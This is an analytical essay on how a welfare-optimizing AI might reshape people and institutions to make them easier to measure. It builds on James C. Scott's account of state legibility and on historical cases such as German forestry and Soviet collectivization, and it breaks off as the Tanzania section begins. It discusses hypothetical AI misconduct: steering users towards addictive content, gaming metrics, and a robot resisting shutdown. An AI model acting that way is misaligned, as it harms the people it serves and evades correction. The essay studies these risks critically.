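# Legibility-seeking by AI systems that optimize social welfare

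## Legibility, high modernism and welfare objectives

An AI system with a benevolent aim might do harm by seeking legibility. A system tasked with raising social welfare can act only on what it can observe and predict. It can do better by getting better instruments, or by changing people and institutions until they are easier to measure. The second approach could destroy things that people value and that the measure leaves out.

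The worry about legibility-seeking AI comes from the study of governments. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, thought that modern states had sought legibility for centuries. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he asked why so many well-meant schemes to improve human life ended in disaster. Most of the vocabulary used to discuss the AI case comes from his answer.

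### Legibility

Legibility is how easily an outside authority can identify, count, compare and predict the people or things it governs. Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) shows why it matters that the authority is an outsider, using the example of a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns each have a Durham Road. These names don't trouble residents, but an ambulance dispatcher who is told that a motorist is hurt on "the Durham Road" has to ask which one. The state's name for the road, Route 77, removes the doubt.

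Scott calls the premodern state "partially blind" because its officials knew little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. Much of his book is about how officials came to learn these things.

Fixed surnames let a government follow one person from the tax roll to the court record to the conscription list, trace who had inherited a property, and keep track of people in an epidemic. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. When Florence attempted a census in 1427, a typical Tuscan gave his name as Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo, which identified him well enough in his village but poorly in a written register. An English tax collector of the period might find that 90 per cent of the male population shared six Christian names. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, decreed that local officials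 assign surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so whole towns took names with the same first letter. He also forbade priests and officials to accept any document that bore another name. Clavería expected the register to cost 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year. But his clerks rarely wrote down the old names, so officials had great difficulty tracing what people had owned and paid before the change.

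Weights and measures were as confusing as names. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Ministers could not reliably compare grain prices between provinces, and the crown often responded to food shortages late and with the wrong remedy. Standard units allowed officials to compare prices and harvests, monitor markets and spread taxes more evenly. Many commoners also wanted standard units, because a lord could raise rents by a quarter by demanding heaped bushels instead of level ones, even if the customary number of bushels stayed the same. On the eve of the Revolution, the commoners' lists of grievances consistently asked for equal measures.

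Land rights were harder for states to record. Scott describes an imaginary village, based on customs he had met in Southeast Asia, where a family owns the trees it planted but anyone may gather the fallen fruit. When a tree comes down, the trunk goes to the family, the branches to the neighbours and the twigs to the poor. Such arrangements were too intricate for a tax form, so early states tended to tax whole communities, whose officials had good reason to understate their acreage. The cadastral map, a survey that links each numbered plot to one owner who owes the tax on it, allowed an official to assess a farm he had never visited and a stranger to buy it. It did not record customary rights like those to the fruit and twigs, and where courts enforced such a system, people could lose the rights it left out. Under the British land settlement in Bengal and elsewhere in India, millions of cultivators,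 tenants and labourers lost customary rights to land that a new class now owned outright.

Scott argues that officials who began by recording a society went on to "shape a people and landscape that will fit their techniques of observation".

Scott sees benefits in legibility, because officials who cannot read a society struggle to improve its welfare as much as to plunder it. He credits the disease statistics of the American Centers for Disease Control with the discovery of Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. He also reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map helped the occupiers round people up, but Scott remarks that it could in principle have been used to feed them. Being invisible to the state does not necessarily make people free. The economist Brad DeLong, in his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound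 (2010), gave the example of the late Roman landlord Flavius Apion, whose hired toughs beat tenants who displeased him while the emperor Justinian could do little about it.

### High modernism, metis and the four conditions

Legibility is ordinary and often useful, so it does not explain the disasters on its own. Part of the explanation is what Scott calls high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines. He traces it to the industrial advances of the nineteenth century and finds it on both the left and the right, especially among engineers, architects and planners. His examples include Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier and the Shah of Iran. Scott distinguishes high modernism from science, calling it a faith that borrowed the authority of science without its scepticism. Its believers also tended to judge efficiency by appearance, so they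 considered a village efficient if its houses stood in straight rows.

Such planners overlooked metis, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical local knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to write down as rules. A freighter captain can navigate any ocean but hands the ship to a harbour pilot near port, because the pilot knows the local sandbars and currents. Much of that knowledge would be useless in the next harbour. Riding a bicycle also takes metis, since nobody learns it from written instructions. Factories rely on metis more than their rulebooks suggest, so workers can nearly halt production by doing exactly what the rules require and nothing else.

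Some metis can be restated in scientific terms. According to legend, Native Americans told the first settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott grants that a botanist could restate this advice in terms of soil temperature and frost risk. The restatement would probably be accurate, but using it would take instruments and records that a farmer who watches the oak leaves doesn't need. Scott also acknowledges that local knowledge is often bound up with domination and exclusion. He claims only that formal schemes cannot work without some of the practical knowledge their designers dismiss.

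Scott then names four conditions that combine in the worst cases, among them Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers:

1. the administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the registers, maps and standard units already described;
2. high-modernist belief;
3. an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design;
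4. a civil society too weak to resist.

James C. Scott argues that administrative ordering gives a state the capacity to remake society, high modernism gives it the desire, authoritarian rule gives it the determination, and a weak civil society offers little resistance. "All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster," he writes. A later chapter counts only three because it treats the wish for administrative order as part of high modernism. He thinks the same utopian ideas could even spur reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to bargain with organized citizens.

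So anyone who applies Scott's argument to AI has to identify not only legibility but also what would correspond to the high-modernist belief, the coercion and the lack of resistance.

### Giving an AI system a welfare objective

Most AI systems have narrow goals, such as translating a document or choosing a delivery route. Suppose a city instead gives a system control over budgets, permits and benefits, with the broad goal of making residents as well off as possible. Almost everything the system could do would help some residents and hurt others, so it would need a way to weigh the gains against the losses.

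In economics, a social welfare function is a rule that turns facts about how everyone fares into one score for the whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the usual notation, W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). Here x is a possible state of society, U₁(x) is a number for how well the first person fares in it, and so on through all n people. W combines these numbers into the score.

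Consider a society of three people and two policies.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| Policy B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule adds up the scores and picks policy A, 21 against 18. The maximin rule compares only the score of the worst-off person under each policy and picks policy B, 5 against 2. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst position, then the third, but it would also choose B here. The choice between utilitarianism and maximin depends on what a society owes its members, so more data about Ana, Ben and Carla would not settle it. Both rules also assume that scores are comparable between people, so that a 5 for Ana and a 5 for Ben stand for equally good lives.

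*Steering the Herd* (2025) simulates a language model as a planner that controls the quality of information reaching a group of agents who also learn from one another. It defines social welfare in utilitarian terms, as the agents' total expected utility, with later utility counting for less. Biased planners, whose goals did not match the agents' interests, cut that total by 40 to 50 per cent. This loss can be calculated exactly only because the experimenters specified the agents' utilities themselves, and no such list exists for the residents of a city.

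*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models as the "sovereign allocator" of a small community. Each model assigned tasks one at a time to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. Its score was (1 − Gini) × return on investment. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same share towards 1 when one recipient has everything. Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Most of the models favoured total output and accepted severe inequality. A fixed rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest so far scored 36.46, while the best model scored 30.13.

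For the welfare part of that score, Shi and colleagues treat each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off. The formula doesn't account for whether the recipient would want the work. This hardly matters in a game between language models, but a city that measured welfare by jobs would likewise overlook whether people wanted them.

### Proxies and partial observability

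A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. France's door-and-window tax, which lasted from the 1790s until 1917, used the number of openings in a house as a proxy for its size. Assessors could not easily measure the inside of every house, but they could count the openings from outside, and bigger houses had more of them. The proxy worked until people learned what it was. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and Scott reports that the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century.

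The assessor outside the wall also illustrates partial observability, in which an agent sees only part of the state of the world and must infer the rest. This problem is distinct from reliance on a proxy, though the two usually occur together. An assessor who counted every window correctly would still be relying on a proxy, while one who was allowed to measure rooms but had time to visit only one street in ten would be measuring the right quantity but lack data for most streets.

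A system with a welfare objective has both problems. How well a person's life is going can't be measured directly, so U₁ to Uₙ have to be estimated from indicators, each with its own gaps. Income is easy to record, but two people on the same income fare differently if one of them has a costly illness. Health records cover only people who go to a clinic. Surveys cover only people willing to respond, and one person's "fairly satisfied" may be another's "very satisfied". National income is the most familiar indicator, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it tracks social welfare only under stringent assumptions, the most conspicuous being that incomes are already distributed in the best possible way. Economists have proposed many alternatives, and a United Nations expert group is working on measures "beyond GDP". Better indicators can bring estimates closer to people's actual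 welfare, but they still measure it indirectly.

Suppose Ana's score of 2 under policy A reflects her income, but the records miss her vegetable garden and the neighbours who mind her children. With these included, her true score is 6. Policy B would move her to town, where she would have a flat and a wage but no garden or such neighbours, and her recorded score of 5 would be accurate. Maximin still picks B using the recorded scores, but would pick A using the true ones, since the worst-off person would then have 6 rather than 5. The omission reverses the decision even though the rule for weighing people is the same. Once Ana has moved, the records also describe her life much better than they did before.

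In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell observes that a government cannot see its people directly, only statistics and categories about them. He finds the old planners' ambitions again in Silicon Valley's faith in algorithms and objective functions. But he doubts that large language models fit the high modernist pattern, because they are not sets of rules in the way a tax code is. He leaves open whether they can capture some of the tacit knowledge that Scott valued, which people use but cannot fully state.

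By Scott's account, a benevolent aim may increase the pressure towards legibility. A ruler who wants only some grain and a few conscripts can manage with little knowledge of the population, but one who wants to change how people work or look after their health needs to know a great deal about them. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) remarked that planners also reshaped the social world to make it more knowable, and that for their own administrative purposes they often succeeded. An AI system told to maximize welfare would also govern from a distance, on incomplete information, with a goal that requires detailed knowledge of millions of lives, which raises the question of whether it would act as those states did.

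## What counts as legibility-seeking

Many actions make people easier to measure, and most of them are harmless. An action by an AI system counts as legibility-seeking only if it meets three conditions:

1. It changes people or institutions, and not only the system's instruments for observing them.
2. It makes facts that matter for welfare easier for the system to know or predict.
3. The system takes the action for that reason.

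Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit. The right amount depends on how active the person is, but the system has only the step count from a fitness tracker. It would gain if the person exercised more, because that improves fitness directly. It would also gain from better tracker software, because a more accurate step count leads to better advice. Everitt and colleagues call the first an incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information, and point out that a single intervention can serve both.

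Neither intervention is legibility-seeking. Extra exercise changes the person for the sake of fitness, and new software changes only the tracker. But suppose the person mostly swims, which the tracker doesn't detect. Persuading them to walk instead would be legibility-seeking, because they would be no fitter, but the step count would now reflect nearly all their exercise and the calorie advice would improve. They might also lose their friends at the pool, which neither the step count nor the fitness score measures.

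The programmer David MacIver (2020), in *Legibility as a relationship*, treats illegibility as the amount of work a particular observer has to do to understand something. By that measure, a tracker that could detect swimming would make the swimmer more legible without changing the swimmer. So one way to predict people better is learning, which improves the model of them. The other is steering, which changes them to fit the model, and legibility-seeking is a kind of steering.

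### Testing for the reason

The hardest condition to check is the system's reason for acting. A simple test is whether it would still act this way if it already knew the facts. A fitness system that already knew how far the person swam each week would gain nothing by ending the swimming. Governor Clavería would have had little use for his catalogue of surnames if his clerks could already tell every Filipino taxpayer apart.

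The test adapts a definition of intention from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he could have the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect. The bricked-up houses of rural France were also a side effect, because the treasury would still have collected its door-and-window tax if nobody had altered a house.

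The simple question can give the wrong answer when ignorance has led a system into a mistake. In the earlier example, the maximin rule moved Ana to town because the records missed her garden and her neighbours. With full knowledge, the system would have left her where she was. But it moved her because its records showed her as badly off, not to find out about her. A more careful test leaves the system's current beliefs unchanged and guarantees that it will learn just as much if it does nothing to people. If doing nothing then scores at least as well, the system was seeking legibility. Under this test, the system would still have moved Ana, so it was not seeking legibility.

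An AI system can arguably act for reasons even if it has no model of the world with which to foresee results. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) holds that an agent can intend only results that it foresees, which would rule out systems that have no such model and repeat whatever earned a reward in training. But *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that even these systems may meet a definition from the philosopher Antony Duff, on which an agent acts with intent if it wants a result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Training makes these systems more likely to take actions that tend to lead to reward, which is arguably similar enough to acting on a belief.

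Ward and colleagues also define intention purely by behaviour, which offers a way around the dispute. Engineers could give a system the facts it lacks, in simulation, and see whether it still changes people. They might have to retrain the system, since a habit it learned without those facts could persist after the reason for it had gone.

Nobody can rerun a government in this way, so a second test, from Duff, is more practical for historical cases. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. If every Filipino family had taken a new surname but the tax registers had remained as confused as before, Clavería would surely have called his decree a failure.

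### Six hard cases

All six actions in the table can make people easier to measure or predict, so the verdicts depend on whether the action changes people or institutions and on why the authority takes it.

| Action | Does it change people or institutions? | Would it still happen if the authority knew the facts? | Is it legibility-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a census | No | No | No |
| Issuing a national identity number | Yes, once institutions require it | Probably not | Yes |
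| Replacing forty benefits forms with one | Only if the benefits change too | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |
| Moving scattered households into planned villages | Yes | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |
| Narrowing a curriculum to what is tested | Yes | Yes, if the aim is higher scores | Only if the aim is comparison |
| Pushing users towards predictable tastes | Yes | Depends on what earns the reward | Depends on what earns the reward |

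A census is meant to gather facts about people, and counting them mostly doesn't change them. But people may come to feel and behave differently because an institution has classified them, an idea that Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, take from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A census that offers a fixed list of ethnic groups could, over decades, make people identify more firmly with one of them. This would be legibility-seeking only if officials drew up the list to sort people more neatly.

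An identity number on its own is a label, like Route 77. It starts to change institutions when employers, banks and schools have to ask for it, and a person without one can't open an account. A compulsory number meets all three conditions, since its purpose is to tell people apart, but it may still be a good idea. In a reply to Scott for Cato Unbound, the economist Donald Boudreaux treated the American Social Security number as a threatening but useful form of legibility, which businesses had used for their own purposes.

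The benefits form is harder to classify. If the forty benefits stay the same and only the paperwork shrinks, the office has changed an instrument. But an office that moves to one form may also drop any benefit whose rules don't fit on it, such as an allowance for fishermen whose income depends on the season. Whether this counts as legibility-seeking depends on why the office merged the forms. If it wanted to save claimants time, it would still want to do so even if it already had all their details. It might even abolish the form, which is roughly the ideal of the "proactive state" that *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) discusses, where services arrive before citizens ask for them. An office that only wanted to compare claimants would have no reason to simplify the paperwork once it had their details. The same paper argues that welfare states have always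 combined assistance with discipline, so a real office could easily have both motives.

A planner may move households into planned villages both to get better records and to make clinics cheaper. Suppose the planner estimates that the move itself would lose 5 units of welfare, while better records would add 4 and cheaper clinics another 4. A planner who already had the records would gain only 4 units and lose 5, and so would leave people where they were. The move is therefore legibility-seeking. If the clinics were worth 7 units, the planner would move people even with perfect records, so the move would not be legibility-seeking.

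Now suppose the clinics are worth 4 again but the move costs only 3. The planner would go ahead for the clinics alone or for the records alone. Because the clinics are enough, the simple question suggests that the records played no part. Ward and colleagues deal with such cases by looking for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would make doing nothing just as good as moving. Here, that set contains both the records and the clinics, so both are reasons for the move.

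Real planners may have had another motive, the high modernist taste for visual order. Scott attributes this taste to Tanzania's village planners in a passage that Rob Horning quotes in his essay *The slovenly wilderness*. An official who wanted straight rows for their own sake would have wanted them even with complete knowledge of every household. To the extent that the planners had this motive, Scott's example falls outside the definition, although the villages became easier to administer.

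A school that drops music to spend more time on tested subjects usually does so to raise its scores, because its funding or reputation depends on them. It would do the same even if it knew exactly how much each child had learned. A ministry might instead narrow the curriculum so that one exam could compare pupils across the country, which would be legibility-seeking. The children may lose the same music lessons in both cases, but the remedies differ because better information about pupils would remove only the ministry's reason for the change.

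Ward and colleagues provide a toy model of the feed. A recommender earns one point whenever a user watches what it shows. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and will also watch anything addictive. In the original example, the recommender can infer the preference, so it earns the point either by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content. If it couldn't infer the preference, a guess would earn half a point on average, while addictive content would still earn a full point. The recommender would then show addictive content because it lacked information about the user, and it would lose nothing by dropping that content once it could infer the preference. But if addictive content kept people watching for longer than their preferred genre did, even a fully informed recommender would show it. It would then be exploiting users for their attention, whether or not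 they also became more predictable.

### Surveillance, gaming, power and interpretability

Surveillance is an alternative to legibility-seeking, not a form of it, because it gathers more facts about people without reorganizing their lives. Farrell and Fourcade observe that there is now "no need for a new Haussmann", the official who cut wide boulevards through the crowded streets of nineteenth-century Paris, because phones, doorbell cameras and purchases already expose people to view. Surveillance can still do serious harm, and people who know that someone is watching may behave differently. If a privacy law stopped a welfare system from watching people, the system might have a stronger incentive to standardize them.

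Gaming a metric while society stays the same is also not legibility-seeking. A government that reclassifies the unemployed as trainees will report lower unemployment, though nobody's life has changed and the figures have become less informative. Legibility-seeking can make the figures more accurate, as it did for the swimmer who took up walking, so an auditor who checked only for false data would find nothing wrong.

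AI researchers also worry that a system might seek power whatever its goal, since money, influence and freedom from being switched off help with almost anything. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists shutdown because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Such a robot doesn't need to know anything about anyone's welfare, and a welfare system could make a population more legible without gaining any new authority. Power-seeking and legibility-seeking often go together because a legible population is easier to control, but a system that still sought control after it had learned all the facts would be seeking power rather than legibility.

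Finally, many researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily humans can follow an AI system's reasoning. This kind of legibility, in which people understand the system rather than the reverse, may help them notice when a system has started to reshape them.

### When legibility is worth its price

Legibility-seeking is a failure when people lose more from the change than they gain from how the authority uses its new knowledge. The definition alone does not imply that legibility-seeking is bad.

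Suppose the city had moved Ana to improve its records. Her recorded score would rise from 2 to 5, but her true score would fall from 6 to 5. If the better records allowed the city to give her help worth 3 points, she would end up at 8, better off than before the move. If the help were worth less than 1 point, she would end up worse off. Her recorded score would rise in both cases, because the city's records never included the garden and neighbours she gave up.

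People usually lose little when the old practice survives beside the new one. People in Durham could keep saying "the Guilford Road" after the state numbered it. *Codesign for Legibility (to AI and Everyone Else)*, a post on the blog Structure and Guarantees, gives a similar example from software. Programs once had to extract information from web pages designed for human readers. Many site owners then added separate interfaces for programs, and people could go on reading the pages. The same post proposes making some roads more like subway tunnels, so that self-driving vehicles face fewer surprises. This might work well on a freight route, but on an ordinary street the surprises to be removed would include children playing and neighbours stopping to talk.

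It also matters whether the people affected want the change. French commoners asked for uniform units of measurement because their lords were exploiting the unequal ones. A welfare-optimizing system that could find out only whether people had complied could not tell whether they had wanted the change.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting harmful legibility-seeking from AI can be set out as follows.

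1. The system scores welfare on incomplete observations.
2. It can raise its score by changing people as well as by learning about them.
3. Changing them is often cheaper.
4. The changes destroy things that people value and the score omits.
5. Nobody corrects the system in time.

If all five premises hold, a system that maximizes its welfare score will often make people easier to measure but worse off, and the damage will last. The first three premises explain why the system would seek legibility, the fourth explains why this harms people, and the fifth explains why the harm isn't corrected.

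This argument is a reconstruction. Several works contain parts of it, but no author appears to have stated it in full. Horning applies Scott to the AI industry and quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who writes that an algorithm creates its own world and "imposes its model upon the world", punishing people who don't fit. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) extends Scott's account to the abstractions of software. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) examines how states impose calculability on society, with AI systems that optimize tax policy as its example.

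*Codesign for Legibility* comes closest to premises 2 and 3, because it recommends changing the world to suit the model. It argues that complex models take more resources to find and run, so engineers should alternate between improving the model and simplifying what the model describes. The post's examples are mostly machines and infrastructure, though it also speculates about replacing human organs with artificial ones that are easier to understand. A welfare system could apply the same reasoning to households and make forty kinds of living arrangement alike, if that took fewer resources than learning how each one works.

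The main reply is that better models would make this unnecessary. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thin descriptions, such as test scores and lengths of hospital stay, from thick ones, which explain what an activity means to the people involved. Large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only human analysts could write and interpret thick ones, and there were never enough analysts. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do part of this work. A city could let Ana and everyone else describe their lives in their own words instead of fitting them into categories.

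This reply bears most directly on premises 1 and 3. Observations would be more complete, and learning about people would become easier relative to changing them. Farrell and Fourcade add that machine learning discards less information than the old bureaucracies did. For example, Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and can move them as their habits change. If a system can handle that much variety, it has less reason to reduce it. The reply is weaker if AI also makes changing people easier, for example through persuasion or automated enforcement. Premise 3 depends on how hard it is to learn about people relative to changing them, so making learning easier is not enough to refute it.

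The reply also weakens premise 4, but only if the system's score includes what the system has learned. A better model might predict from Ana's account of her garden exactly how much she would miss it, and the system could still move her because its score counts only income and housing. Kommers and colleagues want institutions to represent what people value in a richer form than a single metric, but a social welfare function eventually has to turn that description into a number.

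Premise 2 still holds despite the reply, because a system with authority over budgets and permits can change people however good its model is. This authority corresponds to the coercive state in Scott's account. A system that treats its score as a complete measure of welfare roughly matches his high-modernist belief. Premise 5 corresponds to his weak civil society, a problem that better models could make worse. Farrell and Fourcade point out that people can contest a category only if they know it exists. American lenders once refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone could see the pattern on a map. Some newer lending models use signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. It is harder for people who let their phones run down to find one another and organize than it is for neighbours who can't get a loan.

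## What the planning disasters show

No AI system has yet governed a society, so most of the evidence for the argument comes from human planners. The most relevant of Scott's cases are German scientific forestry, Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers in the 1970s. In each, an authority made something complicated more regular, and serious losses followed. These losses support the argument about AI only if the search for legibility helped cause them. Coercion, crop seizures or bad farming advice might explain them better.

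### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, German rulers wanted a steady income from their forests, and many officials feared a wood shortage, though historians still disagree about whether it was real. To decide how much to fell each year without using up the forest, a forester had to know how much timber it held and how fast the trees were growing. Both were hard to estimate in an old mixed forest, where trees of different species, ages and sizes stood side by side.

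Scott describes an early solution in which foresters counted the trees. They sent assistants through a plot with nails of five colours, one for each size of tree. The assistants hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk, then worked out the number of trees of each size from the nails left over. This was learning rather than steering, because it left the forest as it was.

Measuring whole forests took far more work. In Prussia, the chief forester Georg Ludwig Hartig tried to estimate how much wood every stand would yield over a full rotation, the time between planting and felling, which could last a century. He then divided the felling into twenty-year periods that would each yield about the same volume. The method was too cumbersome for large forests. By 1820 his counterpart in Saxony, Heinrich Cotta, had settled on a simpler plan that assigned each period an area of land and used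 volume only as a rough check. Planning by area takes much less measurement, but equal areas yield equal amounts of wood only if their trees are very similar.

In 1788, an official in the Austrian tax office worked out the ideal that foresters came to call the normal forest, which has equal plots of every age, from newly planted to ready for felling. If such a forest covers 1,000 hectares and its trees take 100 years to mature, workers fell and replant the oldest ten hectares every year. A clerk who had never seen the forest could forecast the area harvested each year by dividing the forest's total area by the number of years its trees take to mature.

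The rules also had to be simple enough for the staff to follow. Hartig's eight general rules of 1808 left his poorly educated underforesters as little room for judgement as possible. The rules suited beech woods, but foresters applied them elsewhere too, and stands of a single species and age became the ideal. By 1900 about two-thirds of Germany's forest was coniferous, and nearly all of the coniferous forest was pine and spruce.

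The new forests left less room for villagers who had used the old ones for grazing and firewood. *Lords' Forestry for People's Basic Needs* (Iida, 2019) describes how the Prussian authorities planted fast-growing conifers while granting their subjects wood for building and heating. The two uses conflicted, and the authorities eventually bought out the subjects' entitlements.

The trees did well at first. Net receipts per acre in German state forests rose by more than 460 per cent between 1817 and 1900, partly because the price of wood more than doubled. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), a study of spruce forests in Saxony, reports that widespread storm and insect damage later began in the large conifer stands. The soil beneath them grew more acidic, and by 1923 a forester had documented that spruce grew more slowly after repeated rotations.

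The size of the loss is uncertain. Scott quotes a forester's estimate that pure spruce loses 20 to 30 per cent of its production within two or three generations. But on long-term plots in south-western Sweden, the second generation of spruce produced 40 per cent more wood in its first forty years than the first generation had. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) also found that spruce and beech stands were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960. Warmer weather probably explains much of the Central European increase, and nitrogen from air pollution probably helped in Sweden. Either could hide damage to the soil, since nobody knows how fast the same trees would have grown on healthier ground. Still, these results rule out the simple story that the planted forests died.

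The risk of planting so much spruce has become clearer since 2018, when drought and bark beetles began to kill it on a large scale. *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel 2024) reports that the area of spruce in Germany shrank by 460,000 hectares, about a sixth, in ten years. Growth across all German forests fell by about 20 per cent in that time, though the ageing of the forest also contributed. Even so, Germany has more standing timber than any other country in the European Union.

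In his 1999 London Review of Books review of Scott's book, the economist Paul Seabright complained that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The complaint is fair, because the forests that the planners replaced were often already in poor condition. According to *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*, overcutting, grazing and the removal of leaf litter had caused severe deforestation by the time industry began to demand more wood. So scientific forestry should be compared with what a worn-out forest would have produced under some other management, which no one can observe.

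The case for blaming legibility-seeking is also weaker than Scott suggests. Foresters chose conifers largely because they grew fast, sold well and were easy to replant after clear-cutting. A forester of 1830 who knew the position and age of every tree would still have had these reasons to plant spruce. The layout of equal plots, each with trees of a single age, fits the definition of legibility-seeking better, because much of its value was that it made the harvest easy to predict. But it also made felling cheaper, so the foresters had mixed motives even here.

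Now that measuring is easier, the same forests can be surveyed without being made uniform. For the 2022 inventory, about 100 teams measured 520,000 trees at nearly 80,000 points laid out on a grid. From that sample, statisticians can estimate the timber in 11.5 million hectares of forest, 79 per cent of it mixed. The grid is as regular as Hartig could have wanted, but it exists only on the surveyors' maps and doesn't restrict how the trees grow.

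German foresters also corrected their mistakes, though slowly. By the 1880s some were arguing for mixed forests, and in the 1920s foresters in Saxony planted circular groups of beech among the spruce, 40 to 50 metres apart, to restore the soil and provide seed. A century later, young beeches were growing up to 69 metres from the old ones, and the groups had improved the soil up to about 40 metres from their centres. These foresters could publish their doubts and test them in the forest without being executed for sabotage.

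### Soviet collectivization

Soviet planners wanted grain to feed the cities and to trade abroad for industrial equipment. In 1926 four-fifths of the population were peasants, and their grain lay in millions of barns. Officials could not easily tell how much each household had or how much it could spare.

In late 1929 Stalin began to force peasants to give up their land, animals and tools and to work on collective farms. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of rural households belonged to one, and in Ukraine almost 70 per cent did. In *Stalin's Famine*, the economist Natalya Naumenko explains that this helped the state because officials could search one collective granary more easily than a hundred homes, so they could take all the grain beyond what peasants needed to live on.

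Peasants then had little reason to produce a surplus, and the harvests of 1931 and 1932 fell short of the plan. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates that the famine that followed killed about seven million people. Other estimates range from six to ten million. Ukraine had a fifth of the Soviet population but about 40 per cent of the deaths.

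The Soviet Union had enough grain to prevent the famine. The 1932 harvest was almost twice as large as the 1921 harvest, which preceded an earlier famine after years of civil war. It was also about as large as the 1936 harvest, which was not followed by mass starvation. Ukraine's own harvest would have fed Ukraine if the government had not taken more than 40 per cent of it, and the rest of the country did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid famine. Bad weather, the usual alternative explanation, doesn't predict where in Ukraine the harvest fell.

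Markevich and colleagues compared provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus that had produced similar amounts of grain in 1932. They found that the government took more grain from provinces with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians, and that more people died there the following year. A province with only Ukrainians would have had about 50 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with none, when the normal death rate was around 20. The pattern also held outside Ukraine. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, the famine would have killed 92 per cent fewer people in Ukraine and 77 per cent fewer in the three republics together. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin intended this, and no one has found a document in which he orders it. The study leaves out Kazakhstan, where more than a million people died, because the mortality records from there are unreliable.

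Extraction and ethnic bias explain most of the deaths, and legibility made the extraction possible. Naumenko found that, among Ukrainian districts with similar soil, past productivity and weather, those with more households on collective farms had higher mortality in 1933. This is some of the best quantitative evidence that making people easier to inspect can do harm. It isn't conclusive, because officials also collectivized ethnically Ukrainian areas more intensely, so some of the difference may reflect the same ethnic bias.

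Collectivization made grain easier to seize, but it did not show the government how much grain there was. Official production figures became so exaggerated that historians have had to reconstruct the harvests from secret procurement records, weather and geography. Officials took too much from usually productive regions, partly because they could not tell how poor the harvests there had been. Peasants with spare grain hid it to avoid harsher demands. The state had also banned private trade in food, so this grain could not reach the starving through markets.

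So Stalin probably did not collectivize mainly to learn facts. If he had known the contents of every barn, he would still have wanted to control the peasants and take their grain. Scott accepts that collectivization served these aims well, calling it a "rough-and-ready instrument" for appropriation and political control (quoted in DeLong, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, 1999). The political scientist Russell Hardin went further and argued that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not because planners ignored local knowledge. The harvest figures fit Hardin's view, since bad incentives could reduce output even if peasants still knew how to farm.

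After the famine, the government tied each farm's quota to the area it was assigned to sow. The assigned area was a crude proxy for the harvest, but it was fixed in advance, so a farm that produced more could keep more. The government also let peasants keep private gardens and animals and sell what they had left. In this case a simple measure protected people because it limited what officials could demand.

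### Tanzania's villages and Brasília

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted farmers to live in villages so the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and electricity. Most of them lived in scattered homesteads near their fields. Few moved when he asked them to, so between 1973 and 1976 the government moved them by force.

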